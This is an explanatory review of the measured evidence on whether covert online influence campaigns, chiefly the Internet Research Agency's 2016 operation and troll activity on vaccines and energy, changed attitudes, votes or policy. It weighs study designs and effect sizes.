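# Do coordinated online influence operations change attitudes and laws on technology? The measured evidence

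## What influence operations are, and what would count as an effect

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what a public thinks or does. The term can include propaganda that a government broadcasts under its own name, but here it means only covert campaigns, whose organisers hide who they are, because most of the concern about social media is about these. Governments, companies and contractors have run covert campaigns about elections and wars, as well as vaccines, 5G networks, internet rules, energy and AI data centres. Investigators can often show that such a campaign took place, but there is far less of the separate evidence needed to show that it changed anyone's attitude or a law.

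### Terms

A bot is an account run by software, such as one that repeats the same slogan against phone masts every ten minutes. A troll is a person paid to post under a false identity. Before the 2016 US election, staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as an African American group and bought a Facebook advertisement telling readers not to vote. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the advertisement.

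A network is state-linked if evidence ties it to a government or its contractors, even without proof that the government gave the order. State-linked networks can target their own country's politics. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed three networks linked to governments or ruling parties in Cuba, Serbia and Bolivia, all of which focused on domestic politics, according to JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023).

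Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is Meta's term for accounts that work together while misleading others about who runs them. The company removes most influence operations under this rule. The current version of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* applies the term only when false identities are central to the operation and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Israel* (Gleicher, 2019) describes a network of 265 accounts, pages, groups and events, run from Israel, whose operators posed as locals and local news organisations, mainly in African countries. Meta applies the rule regardless of content or ideology, so a network can break it without posting anything false or persuading anyone.

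### From a post to a law

For a campaign to change a law by way of public opinion, several things have to happen in turn:

1. Someone makes a post.
2. A real person sees it.
3. That person's belief changes.
4. The person acts on the belief, by voting, protesting or writing to a representative.
5. An official notices.
6. The official makes a different decision.

Much of the published evidence covers only the early steps in this chain. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues, 2025) sorts 80 incidents of foreign manipulation by the operators' strategies, which is evidence about posting. *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference*, a research page from the London think tank ISD, describes an April 2026 case in which two pro-Iran networks on X gained more than a billion views. Views are evidence of exposure, meaning that posts appeared in feeds.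 They do not establish that anyone read the posts, or that the viewers lived in the country the operators were targeting. Engagement (likes, shares, replies and clicks) provides a little more information, but people who already agree may supply most of it.

Even certain and heavy exposure can have no detectable effect on attitudes. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, found that political ads appeared an average of 132 times in the feed of each Facebook user in their comparison group during the last six weeks of the 2020 US campaign. When they removed the ads from other users' feeds, they detected no difference in what those users thought or did.

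Operators have an interest in blurring these steps. Jacob Shapiro, a Princeton political scientist, argued in a talk summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025) that the performance indicators Russian operatives use inflate the impact of their work. Fake letters can also skip some of these steps by reaching an official directly, so a campaign could affect a decision even if the public never saw it.

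### Four ways to look for an effect

One method is to record what appears in people's feeds and link it to their survey answers or to public records. Kim and colleagues did this for the 2016 election with about 13,500 Americans, who installed a tool that captured the ads they received over roughly six weeks. Two data firms matched these people to state voting records. The researchers compared people who had received voter-suppression ads from undisclosed sponsors, of whom the Russian agency was only one, with people who had not, weighting the two groups to resemble each other on 35 characteristics. Turnout was 65.89% among those who had received the ads and 67.75% among those who had not.

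With this design, researchers know who received which ads. But advertisers choose their targets, so the people who received the ads may already have been less likely to vote. Weighting reduces this problem without removing it, and one of the checks fits poorly with the main result, because turnout among people who received the ads did not differ significantly from turnout among people who received no political ads. Kim and colleagues also convert the gap into about 4.7 million lost votes. That is close to 1.86% of the US voting-age population of roughly 250 million, so the conversion works only if nearly every adult received such ads.

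A natural experiment uses an outside event that changes exposure for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as a holiday, an outage or the reach of a transmitter. Sonin and Wright, in *Information Operations Increase Civilian Security Cooperation*, used geographic differences in exposure to a government information campaign in Afghanistan. Exposed civilians cooperated more with security forces, who neutralised more bombs as a result. Studies like this measure behaviour under real conditions, but they depend on the assumption that nothing else relevant differs between the places or days compared, which nobody can fully test. Suitable events are also rare, and a campaign that reaches a whole country at once leaves no unexposed areas for comparison.

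In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees the material, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the material. Most of these are survey experiments, in which participants watch a message and answer questions immediately afterwards. They show what a message can do to someone who pays attention, but outside the survey people scroll past, so the effect may be far smaller. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) estimated that ads for US races below the presidency had about 100 times more effect in surveys (1.51 percentage points, as corrected in the paper's errata) than in the field (0.015 points). Experiments on real feeds avoid this problem, but they usually need a platform's help, and researchers cannot easily switch a covert campaign on for some users and off for others.

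None of these designs measures whether a campaign influenced an official's decision. To study that, researchers trace the decision through filings, emails, minutes, drafts and votes in order, looking for when the campaign's material came in and what changed afterwards. Tracing can show that officials received fake comments and cited or ignored them, and it can show that a campaign wasn't responsible for a decision made before it began. But it covers only one decision at a time, researchers can't observe what would have happened without the campaign, and officials seldom write down all their reasons.

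### Reading an effect size

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If support goes from 50% to 52%, it has risen by 2 points. A standard deviation measures how spread out the answers are, and researchers use it to compare questions with different scales. If a share *p* of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). For an even split, that is 0.5, or 50 points. An effect of 1.5 points is then 0.03 standard deviations, which is the conversion Hewitt and colleagues give.

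Suppose researchers randomly assign 10,000 people to two equal groups, then show one group posts against a data centre and show the other nothing. Afterwards, 51% of the first group and 50% of the second oppose the data centre. The difference is 1 percentage point, or 0.02 standard deviations. Its standard error, a measure of how much such a difference tends to vary by chance, is √(0.25/5,000 + 0.25/5,000) = 0.01, or 1 point. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from −1 to 3 points. Because it includes zero, the researchers would report no detectable effect.

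An equivalence test checks whether the same data can rule out an effect of a given size. The researchers choose beforehand the smallest effect that would matter, say 3 points, and check whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and 3. (They use a 90% interval instead of the usual 95% because the test consists of two one-sided checks at the 5% level.) Here the interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6, so they can rule out an effect of 3 points but not one of 2, and they have not shown that the effect is zero.

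With only 500 people in each group, the same 1-point difference would have a 90% interval from about −4 to 6 points. A study that small has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 9 points or more, compared with just under 3 points for the larger study. A finding of no effect in the small study is therefore very weak evidence that there was none.

### What ordinary persuasion achieves

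Political advertising is a useful comparison for influence operations because professionals make it with large budgets and researchers have measured its effects at great scale. The comparison is imperfect because a false identity might help a covert operator. Readers may trust a supposed neighbour more than a candidate.

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck) tested 49 presidential ads on 34,000 Americans in 59 survey experiments during the 2016 campaign. The ads moved candidate ratings by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on vote intention was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

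Hewitt and colleagues analysed every test in a larger archive, so campaigns could not leave out ads that failed. The archive covered 617 ads that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns tested on more than 500,000 people through Swayable, a company that employs some of the researchers. The average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 races below the top of the ticket, by 1.2 points in the equivalent 2020 races and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Swayable measured these effects immediately after viewing, so they are better read as upper limits than as forecasts.

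The experiment by Allcott and colleagues is the closest field counterpart. The researchers randomly selected groups from 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and removed political ads from their feeds for six weeks. The confidence intervals exclude effects above 0.043 standard deviations on political knowledge, polarisation, participation and belief in the election's legitimacy. An effect of that size would shift the result of an evenly split yes-or-no question by about 2 percentage points. For opinions of Donald Trump, the limit was 0.024 standard deviations.

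The experiment did not test persuasion alone, however. Only 26% of the presidential ad appearances on Facebook aimed to persuade, while 46% asked for donations, and campaigns showed most of the ads to their own supporters. Allcott and colleagues also cannot rule out that the ads were worth buying, because their upper limit is 30 net votes for every $1,000 of additional spending. An effect too small for a very large experiment to detect may still be worth the money in a close race, and fake accounts can be cheap too.

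Other field evidence also suggests that political persuasion has little effect. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised ads that drew 1.1 million impressions and found a small effect on vote share; they add that such effects tend to fade quickly. Mother Jones reported on research into advertising, mail, phone calls and canvassing, and gave zero as the best estimate of their persuasive effect in US general elections.

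### The reviews of influence operations

Courchesne, Thange and Shapiro carried out the broadest review of effects, working for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) sets out the results. The review included 82 studies published between 1995 and 2020. Each had to examine a specific population that an operation had targeted, compare people exposed to the operation with people who were not, and meet a minimum statistical standard.

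Of these studies, 74% dealt with traditional mass media. Among those, the best-supported results come from exposure lasting four to thirty years. Repeated viewing of foreign-supported television seems to have won votes for pro-Russian candidates in Ukraine and China-endorsed candidates in Taiwan. But the broadcasts in Taiwan backfired with people who already thought badly of China. In a separate study, negative images of Ukraine in Russian media lowered Americans' approval of the country by 10 percent.

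Only 21 of the 82 studies looked at social media, and 14 of those looked only at Facebook or Twitter. These studies followed people for days. Some found shifts in political belief, more xenophobic sentiment or more doubt about vaccines. Little of this research concerns covert networks, because the reviewers, Bateman and colleagues, used "influence operation" broadly to include health misinformation and open state propaganda. Their sources include work on Fox News and Nazi radio. Only one study tested whether a foreign government had swayed voters in a democracy through social media. It examined the Internet Research Agency and found no effect on the beliefs of American Twitter users.

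No study in the review measured effects over weeks or months, the usual length of an election campaign or a public consultation, and none compared one tactic with another. The review included only studies that measured beliefs or behaviour among the people exposed, so it could not show whether any official had changed a decision. Essays such as *Mass media propaganda and social influence* repeat the simplified conclusion that influence operations are effective, which applies much better to years of television than to fake accounts.

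A later synthesis on a related question, *Impact of Exposure to Health Misinformation on Belief in Health Misinformation* (Schmid and Bauer, 2025), pooled 14 studies with 18,115 participants. It found that exposure raised belief in the misinformation by 0.24 standard deviations, several times the effect of political ads. The effect was 0.41 for longer texts but only 0.06 for short statements, with an interval that included zero, and a typical social media post is short. It is also easier to make someone believe a particular claim they have just read than to change their view of a policy. *Authoritarian Propaganda is Effective Across Political Contexts and Audiences*, a re-analysis of experiments presented in April 2026, did find that propaganda shifted policy views, and by similar amounts across many audiences. In those experiments too, researchers controlled who saw the message.

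Four years after the Carnegie review, in the talk that CREST summarised, Shapiro said there was little direct evidence of effects. He argued that direct exposure in the United States is tiny, so if the campaigns work there, they must work through some other channel.

### Why technical issues might differ

Most of these benchmarks come from national elections, in which nearly everyone has already picked a side. Few people hold firm views on spectrum licences or data-centre cooling systems, so messages about these subjects may change more minds, and some evidence supports this. Kalla and Broockman, in *What Campaigns Need to Know*, suggest that advocacy groups may get more for their money in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where party loyalty gives voters less guidance. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* reports that Lynn Vavreck and two co-authors found larger effects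 from television ads in races below the top of the ticket between 2000 and 2018. Shapiro also thinks small short-term effects are possible on less prominent issues.

The evidence for this pattern is mixed. In Hewitt and colleagues' archive, ads' advantage in lower-level races shrank sharply between 2018 and 2020. Coppock and colleagues looked for conditions under which ads work better and found hardly any. Independents were no easier to move than partisans. Ads also did no better in the primaries, when voters knew less about the candidates. They did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance.

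Even if weak opinions move more easily, a covert campaign on an obscure subject may find hardly anyone to persuade, and someone who changes their mind after one post can change it back after the next. Officials, meanwhile, hear about technical rules mainly from organised interests such as companies, trade associations, unions and residents' groups. Many of these have staff who read the drafts, attend the hearings and stay involved for years. A two-point shift in public opinion on a subject that decides few votes gives an official little reason to overrule them.

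A campaign can also benefit when few people follow an issue. If a regulator receives only a few hundred comments on a rule, or a county board hears from a dozen residents, a few invented people could make up a large share of the apparent public response. The advertising experiments don't show how often this happens, because none of them measured effects on officials' decisions.

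## The Russian Internet Research Agency campaign around the 2016 US election

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg, closely linked to the Russian government, whose employees posed as Americans on social media. Much of the research on whether covert online campaigns work is about its campaign around the 2016 US election. More than 80 employees were assigned to the American operation in July 2016, according to *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022). A bipartisan Senate report concluded that they worked at the Kremlin's direction to help Donald Trump and hurt Hillary Clinton.

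Linvill and Warren (2018) sorted the agency's Twitter accounts into five types: right-wing trolls, left-wing trolls, imitation news feeds, "hashtag gamers" who played word games, and "fearmongers" who spread invented scares. They compared the operation to a factory that used interchangeable parts. Most of the posts did not mention the election. Many were about immigration, Islam or race, and some were about vaccines or energy.

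The companies' own figures for the campaign's reach are large and hard to compare. Facebook estimated that 126 million users could have seen the agency's content over two years. Twitter counted 288 million views in the eleven weeks around the election, but one user can account for many views. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tried to produce a Twitter figure more comparable to Facebook's. About 51 million American adults used Twitter, and 63% of the users in their sample had at least one agency post in their feeds, which suggests that 32 million people could have seen one in the eight months before the election.

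### Who received the tweets

Eady and colleagues used three surveys of 1,496 Americans with Twitter accounts. The polling company YouGov ran the first in April 2016 and the last just before the election, then asked respondents afterwards how they had voted. The researchers listed every account each respondent followed and collected the 1.2 billion posts those accounts made over eight months. They identified the agency's posts using Twitter's published list of agency accounts, but couldn't tell which posts respondents had read.

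In the last month of the campaign, respondents received about 4 agency posts a day on average, but the median was zero. Just 1% of respondents (15 people) accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Over the eight months, the feeds contained roughly 680,000 agency posts, or 86% of the 786,634 posts from all the foreign campaigns the researchers tracked. Those 15 people therefore averaged about 30,000 agency posts each, or well over 100 a day.

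Even the average was small compared with the other political material in the same feeds. Respondents received about 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians, so the agency supplied less than 3% of the posts from these three sources. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many agency posts as Democrats or independents did. Most respondents didn't follow an agency account. By election day, 75–80% of exposures came through retweets, mainly by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed.

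The people who received the most posts were mainly those who already favoured Trump, so few of them could have switched to him from Clinton. The posts could still have hardened their views or encouraged them to vote.

### Attitudes and votes

YouGov used 0-to-100 scales to ask respondents for their positions on eight issues, including health insurance, tariffs on China, a border wall and a ban on Muslims entering the country. Respondents also rated their own ideology and placed Trump and Clinton on the same scales, which showed how far apart they thought the candidates were. Eady and colleagues tested whether people who had received agency posts changed their answers more between April and late October than people who had not.

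The researchers detected no such relationship. Of 36 estimates, two were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither showed greater polarisation. Because they compared each respondent's answers with that person's earlier ones, fixed differences between people, such as race or upbringing, could not explain the results. But people who were already changing their minds may have followed different accounts, and the method cannot correct for this.

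The researchers also ran equivalence tests. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. How many points that is on a 0 to 100 scale depends on how widely the answers spread:

| How the answers spread | Standard deviation | 0.2 standard deviations | 0.01 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across the scale | 29 points | 6 points | 0.3 points |
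| Mostly near the two ends | about 40 points | 8 points | 0.4 points |
| Half at 0 and half at 100 | 50 points | 10 points | 0.5 points |

The study measured the change in each person's answer, and these changes may vary less than the answers themselves. If the standard deviation of the changes was 25 points, the limit would be 5 points. The study probably rules out average shifts of more than about 5 to 8 points on a question such as whether to build the wall.

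Advertising rarely has an effect near that size. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which targeted issue ads moved attitudes by about 0.01 standard deviations, a twentieth of their limit. In Hewitt and colleagues' archive, the average survey effect was only 0.03, measured right after people watched an ad. If the agency's posts worked as well as professional advertising, Eady and colleagues' study would almost certainly not have detected the effect.

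The sample was too small to reliably detect an effect the size of the advertising benchmark. An experiment with two equal groups needs about 4 × (2.8/*d*)² people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. That is about 35,000 people for an effect of 0.03 and about 314,000 for 0.01. The study had 1,496 respondents, about 63% of whom had received at least one agency post, so the smallest difference it could reliably detect was about 0.15. Its typical estimates, 0.05 for issue positions and 0.06 for perceived polarisation, are larger than the advertising benchmark but cannot be distinguished from zero in a sample this small.

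The result for votes is more informative. Eady and colleagues used their model to predict how respondents would have voted if nobody had received an agency post, and compared this with its prediction given the posts they did receive. The estimated change in the Trump vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Coppock and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.7 points for presidential ads, which is just inside that interval, so Eady and colleagues' study can't exclude an effect of that size either.

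Eady and colleagues compare their upper limit for the effect with Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, which they call his closest. Kim and colleagues give the same figure for Wisconsin but smaller margins for Pennsylvania (0.72 points) and Michigan (0.27 points). The estimate also applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If the true effect were at the upper limit and the same everywhere, it would add about 0.16 points to Trump's share of the whole electorate, and the margin would move by about 0.33 points if all those voters came from Clinton. That could have decided Michigan but not Pennsylvania or Wisconsin, and Michigan alone would not have changed the outcome of the election.

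This calculation leaves out anyone whom the tweets reached indirectly, through friends or the press. Eady and colleagues say that their results also don't cover Facebook, Instagram, or the Russian hacking of Democratic emails, which was a separate operation. They suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that it had worked.

### People who interacted with the accounts

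A post that someone likes or replies to might have more influence than one they scroll past. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, looked for effects among people who interacted with the agency's accounts. YouGov surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, once in October 2017 and again in November. Twitter gave the researchers the identifiers of 4,256 agency accounts.

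The researchers measured feelings about the other party by a rating from 0 to 100 and by questions about having its members as relatives, friends or colleagues. They measured ideology by a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative and by agreement with ten political statements. They also used Twitter data to measure how many political accounts each person followed and what share of those were on the person's own side. None of these six measures differed significantly between people who had interacted with the agency and people who had not.

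This evidence is weaker than the size of the sample suggests. Bail and colleagues left out everyone who had interacted with an agency account before October, so their main comparison was between 44 people and 1,106. Groups that size gave the study at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.43 standard deviations or larger, before any gain from statistical adjustment. Some of the contacts they counted as interactions might also involve very little attention, such as a friend mentioning an agency account in a tweet.

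The timing is also a problem because, by October 2017, the election was almost a year past and Twitter had suspended many of the accounts, cutting the number active each day from about 300 to 100. Bail and colleagues therefore ran a second test using answers to a five-point ideology question that YouGov asked between February 2016 and April 2018. The test covered 213 people who had interacted with the agency at least once and 67 who had done so at least three times. It also found no significant effect, though ideology is a broad label that people rarely change.

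They describe an audience similar to the one Eady and colleagues found. The best predictor of interacting with the agency's accounts was how one-sided a person's political network already was, followed by interest in politics. Among people who interacted with these accounts, such interactions made up only 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact*, followed Twitter users for a year after an agency account first contacted them, and reported changes in how often the users tweeted and in the tone of their tweets. They did not present this as proof that the contact caused the changes. A person's tweeting can easily change over a year that includes a presidential election, and the agency may have picked people who were becoming more active anyway.

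### Holidays, betting odds and polls

Almond and colleagues looked for something that would change the agency's output without otherwise affecting American politics, and chose Russian public holidays, such as Victory Day on 9 May. Twitter had released 2.9 million English-language tweets from 3,841 accounts that it attributed to the agency, and the number of these tweets fell by about 35% on Russian holidays. The researchers then checked whether the odds in presidential betting markets also changed on those days.

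In the 2016 race, the implied probability of a Democratic win on PredictIt, a market open only to Americans, rose by about one percentage point on Russian holidays, and the Republican probability fell by a similar amount. The pattern was much the same in the Iowa market, while American holidays had no effect. Almond and colleagues calculate that removing all the trolling would have moved the probabilities by about three percentage points, if the effect is proportional to the amount of trolling removed. They do not rely on this calculation, because holidays may also have reduced trolling on Facebook or by accounts that Twitter never caught.

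This design has an advantage over the survey studies because Russian holidays are not timed around American campaigns, so the comparison does not depend on who decided to follow whom. It could also capture effects on people who never saw an agency tweet. The implied effect on votes need not be large. If traders' uncertainty about the final margin had a standard deviation of 5 points, a shift of about 0.4 points in the expected margin would move the odds by 0.03 in an even race. A shift of that size is close to the largest that the interval from Eady and colleagues allows.

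However, the result rests on 15 holidays, and unrelated news on a few of them could produce a shift of one percentage point. The holidays are also not fully independent, because Almond and colleagues compared each one with the ten days on either side, so 1 May and 9 May fall in each other's comparison periods. Their count also seems to include 1 January, which they say elsewhere they left out because Americans have the day off too. Without it, Russia has only seven holidays a year, too few to reach 15 in the period they studied.

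The effect is also hard to explain as persuasion. The odds moved on the holiday and then moved back. If tweets had been persuading voters, one quiet day would have left Trump's odds slightly lower afterwards. Chance or a brief change in the mood of traders who watched Twitter could produce this pattern. The average user in the study by Eady and colleagues would have received only one or two fewer agency posts on such a day.

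In other tests, Almond and colleagues detected no effect of Russian holidays on stock markets or on the Hedonometer, a daily index of how happy the words in English-language tweets are. They also detected no effect on the odds for the 2020 election, although the agency's output still fell on holidays in the period they examined. The 2020 test covered only eight holidays, all about three years before the vote, so it would probably have missed an effect as small as the one in 2016.

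Ruck (2019), in *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls*, also used timing, but without an outside event such as a holiday. The method, vector autoregression, predicts each series of numbers from its own recent values and those of the other series. Ruck found that retweets of the agency's tweets helped to predict Trump's poll numbers a week later, even after accounting for earlier polls. Kim and colleagues summarise the relationship as one extra percentage point for every 25,000 retweets.

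Retweets could predict Trump's gains in the polls without causing them. Almond and colleagues note that the agency's staff reacted to events. For example, the trolls responded when Clinton stumbled on leaving a ceremony on 11 September 2016, and the stumble could also have affected polls taken over the following week. Ruck found that the popularity of Trump's own Twitter account did not explain the pattern, but news events still could.

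The size of the relationship is another reason to doubt that the retweets caused Trump's gains. About 137 million Americans voted in 2016, so one percentage point is about 1.4 million people. If 25,000 retweets had won them over, each retweet would have moved about 55 voters. No measured form of political persuasion has an effect close to that size, so the retweets probably rose and fell with something else that was helping Trump.

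### Advertisements and turnout

Kim and colleagues argue that researchers have studied the wrong messages. Eady and colleagues, like Bail and colleagues, combined all of the agency's tweets and looked for an average effect on attitudes. An ad that tells Black voters to boycott an election targets one group and one action, so its effect might not show up in that average. Kim and colleagues therefore focused on voter-suppression ads on Facebook.

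The researchers' main result was that turnout in 2016 was 1.86 percentage points lower among people who received voter-suppression ads. If the ads had simply gone to people who seldom vote, recipients should also have had lower turnout in 2012, but the researchers reported little sign of this. They also compared recipients with non-recipients who matched them exactly on all 35 characteristics. This sample was smaller, but the gap was larger, at 5.7 points.

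Other checks give the finding less support. Only the broadest of three comparison groups, everyone who received no voter-suppression ads, gave a statistically significant gap. Recipients of voter-suppression ads voted somewhat less than people who had received other political ads, but that difference could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues found that ordinary political ads were associated with higher turnout, so part of the main gap may come from those ads raising other people's turnout. Official records also list only people who voted, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate turnout for some of the people who did not appear.

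Kim and colleagues report that turnout was 14.2 percentage points lower among non-white recipients of the ads in mostly non-white counties of battleground states. They compared this group with white people who received no such ads and lived in mostly white counties of other states. They put the national turnout gap between white and non-white Americans at about 12 points, so most of the 14.2-point difference could have existed without the ads.

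When Kim and colleagues compared targeted people with similar people who did not receive the ads, the gap was even larger, at 17.3 points. They warn that estimates for some of these small groups are imprecise. An effect that large would also be surprising for online ads. They cite a field experiment on two million people in which a digital ad campaign had no average effect on turnout, although some groups did respond.

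Even if the ads reduced turnout, it is unclear how much of the reduction the agency caused. The researchers identified 59,771 voter-suppression ads using a list of words drawn partly from known Russian ads. Their definition included ads that promoted a third-party candidate or attacked a candidate from that candidate's own side, which domestic groups also run. Barncard, in *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*, writes that congressional investigators had traced many of the ads to the agency, but does not say what share.

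This leaves a reasonable case that targeted ads discouraged some people from voting in 2016. It is weaker evidence about Russia.

### The 2025 experiment on X

A newer experiment has revived the claim that the trolls succeeded. Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues published it in *Science* in November 2025. They recruited about 1,300 users of X (formerly Twitter) and used an AI model to find posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. They showed some users more of these posts and others fewer. Within days, the users' ratings of the opposing party shifted by about 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

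In *How Online Radicalisation Works*, the essayist pdjukes argues that the agency's campaign must have worked, because it published hostile partisan content and such content has now been shown to make people more hostile. pdjukes makes the same argument about Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to target American voters. The essay also equates the 2-point shift with the whole growth of US polarisation between 1978 and 2020, whereas the researchers compared it with about three years of that growth.

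The experiment supports one step of this argument, that hostile posts in a real feed can change people's feelings. But the researchers changed how much hostile content people saw from all accounts, most of which belonged to real users. Applying the result to the agency requires knowing how much of the hostile content in 2016 came from the agency, and nobody has measured that. Eady and colleagues' figures suggest the share was small for most people, since the typical user received no agency posts in a given week.

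The experiment makes it more believable that agency posts made the few people who received 100 or more a day more hostile to the other party. Bail and colleagues used the same kind of rating and found no significant change, but they would not have detected a 2-point shift. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 points, a 2-point shift is 0.1 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the smallest effect their main comparison could reliably detect. Disliking the other party more also does not necessarily change a person's vote, especially if they are a strong partisan.

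### Agency accounts in the news

Journalists also spread the agency's tweets. For *The Twitter Exploit* (2018), Josephine Lukito and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin searched 33 major American news outlets for tweets by agency accounts. Between 2015 and September 2017, 32 of the 33 embedded such a tweet in at least one story, for a total of 116 articles. These outlets included *USA Today*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Washington Post* and NPR, though online-only and partisan outlets published the most such articles.

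Only 5% of the tweets contained misinformation, but the accounts misrepresented who was speaking. In 64% of the articles, journalists used the tweets as examples of what ordinary Americans thought. Five accounts supplied 78% of the quotations, among them @TEN_GOP, which posed as Tennessee Republicans, and @Jenn_Abrams, an invented American woman. Both conservative and liberal outlets quoted accounts with conservative personas the most, conservative outlets with approval and liberal ones to criticise them.

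Studies of Twitter feeds would miss this breakout. A person who read an agency tweet in a newspaper doesn't count as exposed in the data of Eady and colleagues, yet may have found the quotation more credible because of the newspaper's name. Lukito and colleagues conclude that estimates based on social media alone are probably too low.

But 116 articles amounts to fewer than four per outlet over almost three years. Many of them cited other sources besides the tweet, though in 12% the agency account was the only source. The articles appeared more often after the campaign than during it, peaking in early 2017, and those published after the election could not have influenced it. The researchers did not measure how many people read the articles or whether any reader's opinion changed. Their evidence shows that journalists can mistake a troll for a member of the public, which matters for any issue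 where reporters use social media to gauge opinion.

### Posts about energy

Agency staff also posted about technology and industry. In a March 2018 report, *Russian Attempts to Influence U.S. Domestic Energy Markets by Exploiting Social Media*, the Republican staff of the House Science Committee counted 9,097 agency posts about US energy policy or current energy events on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram between 2015 and 2017. The posts averaged about eight a day, and their subjects included pipelines, fracking and climate change.

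Using information from Twitter, the staff also reported that more than 4% of the agency's tweets concerned energy or the environment, compared with 8% about the election. The 4% figure and the count of 9,097 do not seem to cover the same posts. Four per cent of the 2.9 million English-language tweets that Twitter released later that year would be more than 100,000, so the count probably misses much of what the agency posted.

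The committee's staff saw the posts as an attempt to hold back American oil and gas, which compete with Russian exports. That motive is plausible, but the agency ran both left-wing and right-wing accounts on other divisive subjects, and its employees may have chosen pipelines simply because Americans were already arguing about them. Researchers can't tell these motives apart by counting posts.

It also cannot show an effect. None of the studies above measured attitudes to pipelines, fracking or climate policy. Eady and colleagues do not include energy among their example issues. Bail and colleagues combined answers to ten political statements into one score, which could hide a change on any single subject. The researchers also did not check whether the posts reached the officials deciding on pipeline permits or energy bills.

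If 4% of the agency's tweets in the last month of the 2016 campaign were about energy or the environment, the exposure figures imply that respondents in Eady and colleagues' sample received an average of roughly one such tweet every six days, though the typical respondent received none.

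## Covert campaigns about vaccines

Internet Research Agency staff posted about vaccines as well as politics and energy. David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at George Washington University, and colleagues studied these posts in *Weaponized Health Communication* (2018), a common source for the claim that foreign trolls damaged confidence in vaccines. Vaccination is a good subject for testing such claims because health agencies record how many people get each vaccine, so researchers can look for changes in behavior as well as in survey answers.

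### Counting bots and trolls on Twitter

Broniatowski and colleagues collected 1,793,690 tweets about vaccines from July 2014 to September 2017. According to the medical blog Respectful Insolence (2018), they asked whether bots and trolls tweeted about vaccines more often than the average user, and which side each kind of account took.

The researchers identified suspicious accounts in two ways. First, they used seven public lists of bots and trolls, according to the medical news site MDedge. MedCity News (2018) reported that the names of Russian trolls came from a list of 2,752 accounts in the technology publication Recode and from NBC News, which had published more than 200,000 tweets that Twitter had deleted. Second, the researchers used Botometer, an Indiana University program that estimates how likely an account is to be a bot, to sort other accounts into probable humans, probable bots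 and uncertain cases.

Russian trolls and the more sophisticated bots tweeted about vaccines at a higher rate than average users and gave about equal attention to both sides. By contrast, "content polluters", accounts that spread malware and unwanted advertising, posted anti-vaccine messages 75% more often than average users did. Their operators may have had no opinion about vaccines and only wanted clicks.

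Most accounts fitted none of these categories. Botometer gave an intermediate score, or no score, to 93% of the accounts in the random sample, and these accounts were more hostile to vaccines than the probable humans were. Broniatowski and colleagues describe such accounts in their introduction as exhibiting malicious behaviour, but write in their discussion that they cannot claim that even most of them are malicious. The method supports only the second statement, since an account may have no score because its owner deleted it. Terry, Ramos and Hall reprint the relevant parts of the paper in *Influential Article Review*.

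The researchers also examined #VaccinateUS, a hashtag they traced to the agency's trolls. They found 253 tweets with it, or about one for every 7,000 tweets in the main collection. The Communication Initiative's *Weaponized Health Communication*, a summary of the paper, reports that 43% of the hashtag's messages favoured vaccination, 38% opposed it and 19% were neutral. The 38% amounts to fewer than 100 anti-vaccine tweets in three years, although the trolls also tweeted about vaccines without the hashtag.

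One of the tweets blamed vaccines on the Illuminati. Broniatowski told Fortune that the hashtag was "the anatomy of a failed information campaign" and that virtually no real users had responded (Vanian, 2018, *Why a Russian Anti-Vaccine Trolling Operation Failed to Resonate on Twitter*).

This study cannot show an effect on vaccination, because the researchers measured what accounts posted and collected no data on potential readers. A high rate of posting about vaccines does not imply a large audience. A troll that devotes 1% of its tweets to vaccines has ten times the rate of an average user who devotes 0.1%, even if the troll has no followers. The trolls also argued both sides, so it is not obvious which way a reader's views would have moved.

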